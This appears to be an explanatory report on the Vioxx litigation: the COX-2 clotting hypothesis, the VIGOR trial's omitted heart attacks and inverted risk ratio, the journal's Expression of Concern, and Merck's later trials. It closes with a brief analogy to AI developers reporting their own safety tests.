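# The Vioxx litigation and the selective reporting of safety test results

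## The drug, the lawsuits and the legal terms

Vioxx was the brand name of rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American drug company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, mostly to people with arthritis. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004, after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx than among those on a placebo. By the autumn of 2007 Merck faced about 26,600 lawsuits over the drug in the United States. That November Merck (2007) announced an agreement to pay $4.85 billion to people who had suffered heart attacks or clot-related strokes.

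Merck ran the main trials of Vioxx, held the results and drafted the prescribing information. In 2000 one of those trials, VIGOR, found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, so Vioxx only appeared to cause them. Much of the later litigation concerned this "naproxen hypothesis". Courts in the United States and Australia, as well as investors and prosecutors, had to work out what the law requires of a company that favourably describes its own evidence of a possible danger. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar question, since they test their own models for dangerous behaviour and report the results themselves.

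### COX-2 and the clotting problem

Ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs. They work by blocking cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and swelling. They also harm the gut, and people who take them for long periods risk ulcers, bleeding and perforations.

In the early 1990s scientists learned that the enzyme comes in two forms. COX-1 is always present in many tissues. It helps maintain the stomach's protective lining and enables platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, to function. COX-2 is scarce in most tissues until inflammation triggers its production. The older NSAIDs block both. A drug that blocked only COX-2 ought to relieve pain just as well without harming the stomach.

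Merck synthesised rofecoxib in 1992. In *McDarby v. Merck & Co., Inc*, a 2008 New Jersey appeals court decision, Judge Payne wrote that Merck was about to lose patent protection on six major drugs and was racing Pfizer to market. Payne described the facts as a jury that found against Merck could have seen them, and expressly left out Merck's defence, so the account's claims about motives call for more caution than its dates.

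Rofecoxib upset the balance between two substances that affect blood clotting. Thromboxane makes platelets clump and narrows blood vessels, and prostacyclin has the opposite effects. Platelets make thromboxane with COX-1, so researchers expected a COX-2 drug to leave thromboxane unchanged, and rofecoxib did. But it also reduced prostacyclin, which they had not expected.

Garret FitzGerald, a cardiovascular pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the study that found this. *Effects of specific inhibition of cyclooxygenase-2 on sodium balance* (Catella-Lawson, McAdam and colleagues, 1999) reports the study, which was designed to measure rofecoxib's effects on the kidneys and was partly funded by Merck. For two weeks, 36 healthy older adults took either rofecoxib, the older NSAID indomethacin or a placebo. Both drugs lowered the amount of a prostacyclin breakdown product in the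 urine, but only indomethacin lowered the platelets' production of thromboxane. Rofecoxib therefore reduces prostacyclin, which prevents clots, without reducing thromboxane, which promotes them.

In the article, which the journal received on 19 October 1998, FitzGerald and his co-authors wrote that if the missing prostacyclin came from inside the blood vessels, more clots would form, leading to more heart attacks and strokes (known as thrombotic cardiovascular events). An experiment with celecoxib, the rival COX-2 drug sold as Celebrex, suggested the same risk. *Systemic Biosynthesis of Prostacyclin by Cyclooxygenase (COX)-2* reported that ibuprofen cut one measure of thromboxane-dependent clumping by 83%, while celecoxib cut it by only 12%.

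The hypothesis had a real gap, because a urine test picks up prostacyclin from the whole body and cannot show where the body made it. Merck pressed this point in its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a briefing for outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), citing rabbit and dog experiments in which arteries made prostacyclin with COX-1. The laboratory work in *LC-MS/MS Confirms That COX-1 Drives Vascular Prostacyclin* supports Merck on that narrow point. Researchers still do not fully understand how COX-2 protects the heart, according to the review *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*.

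The thromboxane half of the theory also has a complication. According to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a drug must block more than 95% of COX-1 before it suppresses clumping enough to matter to patients, and only aspirin and, in certain situations, high-dose naproxen do so. Most older NSAIDs would then offer the heart little protection. Naproxen may be an exception, which is one reason Merck's account of VIGOR was not absurd on its face. Later trials nevertheless supported FitzGerald's main point. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, the FDA concluded that all three COX-2 drugs it had approved were associated with more serious cardiovascular events than a placebo.

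The date of the hypothesis mattered more to the lawsuits than its biological details. Payne cites minutes from 13 April 1998 in which Merck's project team noted the unexpected effect on prostacyclin. This gave Merck a specific reason to worry about clots. A month later, Merck's outside scientific advisers recommended that it systematically collect data on heart attacks, strokes and similar events in all its Vioxx trials. In the second half of 1998, before it sold any Vioxx, Merck set up a procedure for counting these events. Panels of outside specialists reviewed each reported event without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and the events they confirmed were called "adjudicated" events.

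### Relative risk and the evidence at approval

Researchers usually express a danger of this kind as a relative risk, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the comparison group. Suppose 1,000 people take drug A for a year and 1,000 take drug B, and ten people on A have heart attacks against five on B. The relative risk is 2, but a difference of five heart attacks among 2,000 people could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is about 0.7 to 5.8 in this example, so drug A might cut the risk by almost a third or multiply it nearly sixfold.

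If the rates stay the same but each group has 10,000 people, there are 100 heart attacks in one group and 50 in the other. The relative risk is still 2, but the interval narrows to roughly 1.4 to 2.8. It no longer includes 1, the value that means no difference, so statisticians call the result statistically significant.

Strictly, the 95% describes the method rather than any single result. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), which American judges consult, misstates this in a definition that says the true relative risk would fall within "the confidence interval" in 95% of similar studies. Each study produces its own interval, so the word should be plural, as Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects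 Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* points out.

A confidence interval that includes 1 does not show that two drugs are equally safe, because a small enough trial will nearly always produce such an interval. A relative risk also does not show which drug caused the difference. Suppose there are ten heart attacks per thousand people on drug A and five per thousand on drug B. If people on neither drug would have had ten, drug B prevented five. If they would have had five, drug A caused five. A placebo group would show which explanation was right, but VIGOR had none. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that this was because patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have suffered without pain relief and left the study.

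Merck applied for approval on 23 November 1998. It included FitzGerald's study and acknowledged that, in theory, long-term use might carry a clotting risk that the older NSAIDs did not. It also analysed the heart attacks, strokes and other serious clotting events in eight osteoarthritis studies with about 5,400 patients. The *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* contains the figures:

| Comparison | Patients with events on Vioxx | Patients with events in comparison group | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
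| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vioxx against placebo | 14 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.34 to 3.23 |
| Vioxx against older NSAIDs | 34 | 16 | 0.92 | 0.50 to 1.67 |

The 14 events against 4 give a rate ratio near 1 because more patients took Vioxx, and for longer in total. Merck concluded that the rates were similar. The estimates were close to 1, but the placebo comparison was also compatible with a tripling of the risk. None of the trials was meant to test cardiovascular safety, and most were short.

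Maria Villalba, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, counted cardiovascular events of every severity, whereas Merck's figures covered only serious ones. According to Payne, she found more events among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking placebo, with a trend towards more in longer trials, even though the studies had excluded people with recent heart attacks. She did not think the numbers could support a conclusion, writing that it was "impossible to answer with complete certainty" whether Vioxx raised the risk and that the question would need a larger database.

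The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, the date on Villalba's report. The original label, the official prescribing information for doctors, contained no warning or precaution about the heart. The agency told Merck in its approval letter that it might require changes to the label if new safety information appeared. Five years later Kweder told the senators that the original database had not shown an increased risk of heart attack or stroke. Villalba's wording was more careful because it left the question open, whereas Kweder's could be taken as reassurance.

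### From approval to settlement

The Vioxx label first mentioned the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial almost three years after the drug was approved. The FDA approved the label change on 11 April 2002, together with the use of Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis, and Yates (2002), a Merck vice president, sent doctors the new text.

In American drug labels, "Warnings" rank above "Precautions". Merck and the FDA put the cardiovascular findings under Precautions. In VIGOR, 45 patients on Vioxx had serious clotting events, against 19 on naproxen. The section also included two placebo-controlled studies that leaned the other way, with 21 patients on Vioxx against 35 on placebo, and a statement that the significance of these findings was unknown. The new sentence under Warnings was about the stomach and favoured Vioxx.

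The two findings also reached doctors in different forms. The text in Yates's letter includes a relative risk for ulcers and bleeding of 0.46, with a confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.64. For heart attacks and strokes, it includes counts, cumulative rates and a note that the difference was statistically significant, but no relative risk. A doctor would have had to calculate that from the figures, which give about 2.4.

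| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx with no cardiovascular warning | Payne |
| 27 March 2000 | Merck reports the VIGOR results to the FDA and issues a news release | Payne |
| 11 April 2002 | The FDA approves the new label | FDA |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx | Merck |
| 9 November 2007 | Merck announces the $4.85 billion settlement | Merck |

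### What a plaintiff had to prove

Most of the injured people who sued Merck relied on a claim for failure to warn. State law governs such claims and the details vary, but in general the plaintiff has to prove that:

1. the maker knew of the risk, or should have known of it;
2. its warning was inadequate;
3. an adequate warning would have changed what the prescribing doctor did;
4. the drug caused the injury.

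The plaintiffs could cite the 1998 minutes, FitzGerald's hypothesis and then VIGOR as evidence that Merck knew of the risk. Merck could answer that a hypothesis is not a known risk and that VIGOR's results had another explanation. The FDA's approval of the label helped Merck argue that its warning was adequate, but the plaintiffs could attack the decision to put the information under Precautions rather than Warnings.

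Causation has two parts. General causation is whether Vioxx can cause heart attacks, which researchers can answer with clinical trials. Specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's heart attack, which is much harder to establish because heart attacks are common among older people who never took the drug. Even Russ Herman, who chaired the plaintiffs' negotiating committee, called specific causation "a very difficult issue" in Merck's announcement of the settlement.

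The doctor appears in the list because of the learned intermediary rule. The maker of a prescription drug owes its warning chiefly to the prescribing doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risks for the patient. A plaintiff can therefore lose despite a poor warning if a better one would not have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe. The rule fits a market in which companies promote drugs only to doctors, but Merck also advertised Vioxx to the public in magazines and on television, with the skater Dorothy Hamill.

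Preemption is a defence that can end a case before it reaches a jury. Federal law displaces state law where the two conflict, so a drug company can argue that a state court has no power to require a warning different from the one the FDA approved. Whether that argument was valid was still an open question during the main Vioxx trials. The US Supreme Court rejected its broad form for brand-name drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* in 2009, more than a year after the Vioxx settlement.

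In multidistrict litigation, a panel of federal judges transfers similar lawsuits from around the country to one judge for the pretrial work. The federal Vioxx cases went to Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans, while judges in New Jersey, California and Texas coordinated cases in their state courts. According to Merck, these four judges together oversaw more than 95% of the claims. Unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone, each Vioxx plaintiff kept an individual claim, with a separate medical history to argue over, even when several plaintiffs shared a lawsuit.

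No court system could try 26,600 such cases one by one. Judges instead hold a few bellwether trials. The verdicts bind only the parties in those trials, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Fallon scheduled the first federal Vioxx trial for late November 2005. By then, a Texas state jury had awarded one widow $253.4 million, according to CBS News.

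## The VIGOR trial and the three heart attacks left out of its report

Merck began the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research (VIGOR) trial in January 1999, four months before the FDA approved Vioxx. Every NSAID label in the United States included a warning about ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped to prove that Vioxx's label did not need one. Heart risks were secondary in both the trial's design and the article that reported its results.

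### How the trial worked

Claire Bombardier, a Toronto rheumatologist, was the lead author of that article, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 23 November 2000. Two of her co-authors worked for Merck. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) describes how doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About four in five were women, and the average age was 58. The trial randomly assigned 4,047 of them to take 50 mg of Vioxx once a day and 4,029 to take 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The naproxen dose was the usual one, but the Vioxx dose was twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use. Matching dummy pills kept patients and doctors from knowing who was taking which drug. Half the patients stayed in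 the study for nine months or more, and none stayed longer than 13 months.

The main endpoint was a confirmed perforation, obstruction, bleed or painful ulcer in the upper gut. Merck planned to stop the trial once there were at least 120 such events, 40 of them serious, and the last patient to join had been treated for six months, according to *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* by Li, the FDA's statistical reviewer.

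Merck excluded anyone who needed daily aspirin, because aspirin damages the stomach and would have obscured the result. It also excluded people who had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the past year, or a stroke in the past two years. The patients therefore had healthier hearts than many of the people who later took the drug. Since hardly anyone was taking aspirin, any difference in clotting between the groups had to come from Vioxx, naproxen or chance.

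The trial succeeded on its main question. Stomach events occurred in 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen, a relative risk of about 0.5. Li called the difference "very robust", although she objected that naproxen alone could not represent every older NSAID. The later dispute concerned the drug's effects on the heart.

### What doctors could read in the article

The heart attack results took up a few sentences in a section on general safety. Bombardier and her co-authors wrote that 0.1% of patients on naproxen had heart attacks, against 0.4% on Vioxx, a relative risk of 0.2 with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.7. They did not give the number of heart attacks.

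They had also inverted the ratio for the heart results, dividing the naproxen rate by the Vioxx rate, whereas for the stomach they had divided the Vioxx rate by the naproxen rate. A relative risk of 0.2 one way is about 5 the other way, so the figure was not false. But a doctor skimming the summary would have seen 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.2, and could easily have taken all three for good news about Vioxx. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, found no reasonable explanation for the switch. There is one, though it does the authors little credit, which is that the inverted ratio suits the naproxen hypothesis by presenting the result as an effect of naproxen.

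Two other statements in the paper made the finding seem less serious. The rate of death from cardiovascular causes was 0.2% in both groups. The paper also singled out the 4% of patients who, under FDA criteria, should have been taking aspirin because of their medical history. These patients had 38% of the heart attacks, and among the rest the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant. A doctor could reasonably conclude that the danger was to patients who needed aspirin anyway, and that prescribing aspirin would deal with it.

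The article also left out the totals for serious clotting events of all kinds, which later appeared on the label as 45 patients against 19. That comparison included three times as many patients as the one for heart attacks alone. For a doctor judging the drug, this omission was arguably more important than the three missing heart attacks.

### The two cut-off dates

The authors counted stomach events up to 9 March 2000 but heart attacks only up to 10 February. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks after the February date, and none on naproxen did. The article did not mention these three patients or the different cut-off dates. When the omission became public in December 2005, Merck said the heart attacks had happened after a "pre-specified" cut-off date, the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported.

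Prespecifying the end date is a safeguard because it prevents researchers from looking at the results and stopping the count when they look good. Whether Merck's defence works depends on when the date was fixed.

The cut-off date for cardiovascular events was not set before the trial. Merck had established its procedure for confirming these events in 1998, but it planned to pool those from VIGOR with events from other trials later. Bombardier and colleagues wrote that the study design did not specify a separate analysis of them. Without a planned analysis, the study did not need a cut-off date for one.

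The push to look at cardiovascular events came from the safety board, outside experts who monitored patients' welfare during the trial. *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), which appeared on a plaintiffs' website, reports that on 18 November 1999 the board discussed "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" among patients on Vioxx. Thomas Schnitzer, one of VIGOR's authors, also said in an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that the board decided during the study that it needed to look at cardiovascular events. He said it then set the cut-off date without telling the investigators. Schnitzer called it a "cardinal rule" of clinical research to decide when to stop before starting, but by his own account nobody had done so for the cardiovascular events.

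Changing a plan during a trial can be legitimate. Merck originally meant to stop VIGOR after 95 stomach events, but raised the number to 120 because the FDA wanted a larger number of serious events. Li accepted this without a statistical penalty, reasoning that the interim results for the main endpoint had not prompted the change. The cutoff date for cardiovascular events cannot be justified this way, because a difference between the groups was the reason for the cardiovascular analysis.

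Even so, the choice of date is weak evidence of rigging. Patients, investigators and the specialists who confirmed each event did not know who was taking which drug. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, prepared for a meeting in February 2001, says the company ran the trial under "in-house blinding procedures", so its own staff were not supposed to know either. The safety board did know that more events were occurring on Vioxx than on naproxen. But if the board set the date in advance, as Schnitzer said, it could not have known who would have a heart attack in the following weeks. It could have guessed that a longer count would add more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, but a longer count would also add patient time, so the rates might not change much.

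The authors' conduct after the trial is harder to defend. By 9 March 2000 Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, was writing to colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there", according to the plaintiffs' website. From then on, Merck had seen the results it was choosing how to describe. The cut-off date determined what went into the primary analysis, but the authors could still have added a sentence saying that three more patients had heart attacks in the following month.

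The journal's editors made a related complaint in a 2006 reply to the authors. According to *Timeline* (2007), a chronology of the Vioxx affair, they said the cutoff date seemed to have been chosen shortly before the trial ended and was a month earlier than the one for stomach events, which "skewed" the results. Schnitzer remembered the gap as "two weeks or so", which does not fit the dates.

### What the three heart attacks change

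In *Expression of Concern*, the editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) eventually published the counts that the article had lacked, with one table excluding the three heart attacks and another including them. They measured exposure in person-years (one person-year is one patient followed for one year). In the table below, the bracketed figures are rates per 1,000 person-years, calculated from their data.

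| Patients and period | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, to 10 February | 17 (7.3) | 4 (1.7) | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All, with the three added | 20 (7.4) | 4 (1.5) | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| Aspirin not indicated, to 10 February | 9 (4.1) | 4 (1.8) | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| Aspirin not indicated, with the three added | 12 (4.6) | 4 (1.5) | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

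Among all patients up to 10 February, those on Vioxx had 17 heart attacks in 2,315 person-years, a rate of 7.3 per 1,000, and those on naproxen had 4 in 2,316, a rate of 1.7. With the later period included, the totals are 20 in 2,698 person-years on Vioxx, or 7.4 per 1,000, and 4 in 2,699 on naproxen, or 1.5. The Vioxx rate barely changed, and the relative risk rose from 4.25 to 5.00 mainly because the naproxen patients took their drug for a few more weeks with no further heart attacks.

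All three omitted heart attacks were in the Vioxx group, which is consistent with the rates earlier in the trial. At those rates, the naproxen group would be expected to have about half a heart attack in the extra weeks, so zero was more likely than not. The Vioxx group would be expected to have two or three.

The editors had to estimate the person-years up to 10 February, and their estimate was probably somewhat low. It leaves 383 person-years in each group for the remaining four weeks, but 4,047 patients can accumulate only about 310 in that time, even if nobody drops out. The Vioxx rate was therefore probably nearer 7 than 7.3, which makes little difference to the comparison.

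A December 2005 news report, reposted by the plaintiffs' law firm Beasley Allen (2005), gave the omission much more weight. It said the share of Vioxx patients with heart attacks rose from 0.4% to 0.5%, which it calculated as 1,000 additional heart attacks per million people taking the drug. That figure is misleading because the extra heart attacks came with extra weeks of treatment. Schnitzer was more accurate when he said that four times the risk and five times the risk are essentially the same. The two confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

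The three omitted heart attacks matter more for the claim about aspirin. All three patients belonged to the large group with no medical reason to take it. Adding them changes the count in that group from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, and raises the lower end of the confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. By this method the result is still not statistically significant, so the sentence in the article would have remained literally true. But it would have been much less reassuring, because a threefold difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold is not good evidence that these patients were safe.

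In any case, the published data never showed that Vioxx affected the two groups of patients differently. Patients who should have been on aspirin had eight heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen, while the other patients had nine and four. If the four heart attacks on naproxen had been scattered at random among the original 21, there would have been a 12% chance that all of them fell among the 13 that occurred in patients who did not need aspirin. Including the three extra heart attacks raises the chance to 17%. A significant difference in one subgroup but not in another is a common but poor reason to think that a drug affects them differently.

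The larger set of clotting events gave a clearer answer. Three cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, took the figures from documents that Merck had submitted to the FDA. Among patients with no need for aspirin, the relative risk of a serious clotting event on Vioxx was 1.89, with an interval of 1.03 to 3.45. That was statistically significant, if only just, and it concerned the very people whom the article had seemed to clear. (Their paper also has a slip, a remark that no patient in the aspirin-indicated group had a heart attack. The journal's tables show eight.)

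### Could naproxen explain the difference?

According to Berman, the article's discussion attributed the difference in heart attacks to a "coronary protective effect" of naproxen rather than to a clotting effect of Vioxx.

If Vioxx did nothing to the heart, its patients would have had heart attacks at the normal rate, and naproxen would have cut that rate to a fifth, preventing 80% of heart attacks. On the published ratio of 4.25, it would have prevented 76%. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents roughly a quarter. Naproxen, which nobody had tested against a placebo for preventing heart attacks, would therefore have had to work about three times as well as aspirin.

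With so few heart attacks, these figures are uncertain, and the naproxen hypothesis is more plausible at the lower ends of the confidence intervals. If the true relative risk were 1.39, the lower end for the published data, naproxen would need to prevent only 28% of heart attacks to explain it, which is close to what aspirin achieves. Including the three missing heart attacks raises the lower end to 1.68 and the required reduction to 40%. Perhaps the most awkward consequence of the omission for Merck is that it made the naproxen hypothesis look more plausible. For all serious clotting events, naproxen would need to prevent 58% to explain the relative risk of 2.38, or 28% at the lower end of the interval.

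Merck had evidence that naproxen gave some protection against heart attacks. In laboratory tests on blood from people taking each drug, naproxen suppressed platelet clumping by 93%, compared with 92% for low-dose aspirin, about 80% for ibuprofen and about 40% for diclofenac. Patients on naproxen in VIGOR also had more bruises and nosebleeds than those on Vioxx, as expected if their blood clotted less readily. Mukherjee and colleagues cited a six-month study in which another NSAID, flurbiprofen, reduced heart attacks by 70% compared with a placebo.

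Merck's best argument came from its other trials. If Vioxx multiplied the risk of heart attacks several times over, trials comparing it with a placebo or a weaker blood-thinner than naproxen should also have shown an excess. Merck told the FDA's advisers that they did not, citing its osteoarthritis studies, two unfinished Alzheimer's trials with about 2,000 patients and a pooled analysis of more than 28,000 people. These data were relevant, but patients in the osteoarthritis studies took on average about half the VIGOR dose of 50 mg a day. Even at that lower dose, the results had not excluded a tripling of the risk, so the studies could not rule out a large effect at 50 mg.

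FDA reviewers were not convinced that a protective effect of naproxen explained the whole difference in heart attacks. Shari Targum, who reviewed the cardiovascular data, wrote that no prospective placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the hypothesis. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the newsletter of the consumer group Public Citizen, the reviewer thought that Merck's explanation could not be dismissed entirely, but pointed out that naproxen's effect on platelets soon wears off, whereas aspirin's is irreversible.

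Outside experts were also divided, and some had mixed views. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the FDA's advisory committee, told its meeting on 8 February 2001 that the data suggested naproxen gave at least some protection, and he urged the committee not to overstate the risk on the label. By August he had co-written the Cleveland Clinic paper, which called for caution about the whole class of drugs.

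VIGOR had no placebo group, so in that paper Mukherjee and colleagues used placebo patients from four large trials of aspirin. Those patients had heart attacks at a rate of 0.52% a year, compared with 0.74% for patients on Vioxx in VIGOR. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that Vioxx might be promoting clots as well as failing to prevent them. They admitted that comparing patients across trials is risky and that rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart attack. The naproxen patients had heart attacks at about 0.15% a year, so the same method would credit naproxen with preventing 70% of them, nearly the effect Merck needed to explain the VIGOR result without blaming Vioxx. The aspirin trials also enrolled mostly men, while VIGOR enrolled mostly women. The comparison therefore cannot really settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

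Later research found at most a modest benefit from naproxen. In January 2002 the epidemiologist Wayne Ray and his colleagues reported that the odds of serious heart disease were 0.95 times as high in people taking naproxen as in people taking no NSAID, which is practically no difference. Other observational studies found a benefit about the size of aspirin's. None of this research has supported a reduction of anywhere near 80%.

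Naproxen could have protected the heart while Vioxx harmed it, as Mukherjee and colleagues noted in passing. Suppose naproxen worked as well as aspirin and prevented a quarter of heart attacks. Vioxx would still have had to multiply the risk by 3.75 to produce a ratio of 5 between the two groups. For all serious clotting events, it would have had to multiply the risk by about 1.8. The placebo-controlled trial that ended the drug's sale in 2004 found a relative risk of 1.92 for such events. The doses and patients were different, so the close match may be partly luck, but it is consistent with Vioxx raising the risk and naproxen lowering it about as much as aspirin does.

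In November 2000, the naproxen hypothesis was a plausible explanation for part of the difference but a poor one for all of it. The authors could have seen this by doing the division above, but readers of the article would have struggled to do it because they had only a rounded, inverted ratio and no counts.

### The Expression of Concern

On 21 November 2005, lawyers for Vioxx plaintiffs questioned Gregory Curfman, the executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, under oath. They showed him a Merck memorandum dated 5 July 2000 that listed the three additional heart attacks. On 8 December the journal published its Expression of Concern, a formal notice that editors use when they doubt an article but have not retracted it. A federal jury in Houston was then deliberating in a Vioxx case.

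Curfman and colleagues made three main charges. The first was that at least two of the authors had known about the extra heart attacks at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication, so they had plenty of time to add them. The second was that the memorandum contained other cardiovascular data that belonged in the article. The third, based on a computer disk, was that somebody had deleted some of these data two days before the article was first submitted on 18 May 2000. The editors asked for a correction.

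The deletion charge was the most damaging, but it turned out to be the weakest. Many readers took it to mean that Merck had removed the three heart attacks from the manuscript, and the report that Beasley Allen reposted said so outright. Later in the same report, however, Curfman describes what was on the disk. Somebody had changed the number of cardiovascular events in the text to percentages, and a chart headed "cardiovascular events" was empty. Schnitzer said that the authors had deleted an empty table. Replacing counts with percentages made the article less informative, but that is much less serious than deleting three heart attacks.

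The authors replied in two letters in February 2006. Fox News' *Authors Stand by Vioxx Study* quotes the letter from those who did not work for Merck: "We stand by our original article." They argued that the heart attacks came after the prespecified cut-off date, that adding them would not change the conclusions, and that the article needed no correction. The cut-off had also excluded a stroke in a patient on naproxen. Merck (2006) also defended its analysis and stressed that it had promptly disclosed the later events to the FDA and to doctors.

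Schnitzer also said that the investigators outside Merck did not learn of the extra events until six months after publication. If so, the academics listed first on the article lacked information that two of their co-authors had. He said one could argue that they did not need it, because the events were not part of the predefined study. This is hard to accept, because the authors had chosen to write about heart attacks, predefined or not, and had published a specific number under their names.

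The journal reaffirmed its concern in March. Its editors pointed out that the article had never mentioned the cardiovascular cut-off or that it differed from the one for stomach events. They told Pharmaceutical Executive that the authors should have given the two kinds of harm roughly equal space, with tables for both. "Authors are not permitted to include only selected safety data," they wrote. Robert Califf, who ran Duke University's clinical research institute, said in the reposted news report that the three heart attacks did not alter the interpretation, but that Merck's researchers had known about them and had not put them in the paper.

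### What Merck had already disclosed

Merck reported the cardiovascular results to the FDA and issued a news release in March 2000, eight months before the article was published. Its application to change the label, submitted on 29 June 2000, had a special section on clotting events. Merck also told investigators in its other trials to let patients take low-dose aspirin.

The three late heart attacks became public soon after the article was published. In the briefing that Merck completed on 2 January 2001, the rates of serious clotting events were 1.67 per 100 patient-years for Vioxx and 0.70 for naproxen. Those rates correspond to 45 and 19 patients over the whole trial, so Merck was now counting events after 10 February 2000. The FDA posted the full data online for the meeting on 8 February 2001. That month Merck reported a heart attack rate of 0.5% for Vioxx in a news release, instead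 of 0.4%, and it used the higher figure again in May. James Wright, a Canadian physician who later worked as an expert for law firms suing Merck, included the three heart attacks in a bulletin for doctors in January 2002.

Merck can therefore be accused of leaving the three heart attacks out of the article, the document doctors were most likely to read and trust, and of not correcting it, but not of hiding them from everyone. In the summer of 2001 Merck was still sending the article to doctors who asked about the risk, with the updated rate on the last page of a four-page covering letter.

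These disclosures are just as awkward for the journal. Its editors had known about the extra heart attacks since 2001. Curfman said they had assumed the attacks occurred late in the trial and reached the authors too late to include, and that the journal did not routinely investigate such things. After Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, the editors found the disk in their files, discussed it for several days and called in technicians to look for more data. They then hid it in a colleague's office and did not contact the authors. Schnitzer said that when the journal finally acted, it gave the lead investigator one day's notice. PharmaTimes reported in *NEJM credibilty knocked over Vioxx* (2006) that Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, had publicly criticised the journal for delaying the correction.

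The journal also had money at stake. It had sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck, for between $697,000 and $836,000, according to Berman, who drew on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. That investigation found that Curfman had acknowledged under oath that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims. Even without knowing about the July memorandum or the three missing heart attacks, editors could have noticed that the article gave a relative risk for heart attacks but not the number of them. Curfman later said of the change from counts to percentages, "I wished I had had more reservations."

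## Later trials and the 2004 withdrawal

To find out whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, researchers needed trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo or other painkillers. Merck was already running placebo-controlled trials when it received the VIGOR results in March 2000. None was designed mainly to study heart attacks, so what others could learn about the risk depended heavily on which events Merck counted, for how long, and whom it told.

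### ADVANTAGE

Merck's ADVANTAGE trial compared Vioxx with naproxen again, under conditions closer to ordinary practice. The roughly 5,600 patients had osteoarthritis and could take low-dose aspirin. Those on Vioxx took 25 mg a day, instead of the 50 mg used in VIGOR. The trial lasted only 12 weeks. Five patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with one on naproxen.

Six heart attacks prove very little, but the split is almost exactly what VIGOR's rates would produce among 2,800 people followed for 12 weeks, which is about five heart attacks on Vioxx and one on naproxen. The lower dose did not appear safer, although such a small count could easily hide a difference. Because ADVANTAGE also used naproxen as the comparison drug, it could not have explained the VIGOR result no matter how many patients Merck enrolled.

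Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) argued in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* that the trial's main purpose was to promote Vioxx by getting doctors to prescribe it. A seeding trial is a marketing effort that looks like research. Using internal documents that surfaced in two lawsuits, they concluded that Merck's marketing division designed ADVANTAGE and handled its data, and that Merck hid this from the patients, the participating doctors and the ethics boards that approved the study. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, Merck then tracked how many prescriptions those doctors wrote for Vioxx and for a competing drug.

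Merck disputed this. Jonathan Edelman, its head of scientific affairs, said in a statement reported by the trade magazine MM&M that the objectives were scientific and that the critics had relied on a limited selection of documents. Hill and his co-authors acknowledged that litigation documents give an incomplete picture. Hill also argued, ABC7 New York reported, that VIGOR had made ADVANTAGE unnecessary. That argument is weak, because VIGOR used twice the dose, excluded aspirin users and enrolled people with a different disease. A trial can answer a real question and also be marketing, but the secrecy is harder to defend, since the ethics boards had to judge whether the research justified its risks without knowing what Merck wanted it for.

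### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck relied much more on its Alzheimer's trials, which compared 25 mg of Vioxx with a placebo in elderly people. The company hoped an anti-inflammatory drug would prevent or slow the disease. Study 078 enrolled 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment and ran for up to four years. Study 091 enrolled 692 people with Alzheimer's disease for one year. Merck stopped a third trial early, in March 2001, because study 091 had shown no benefit.

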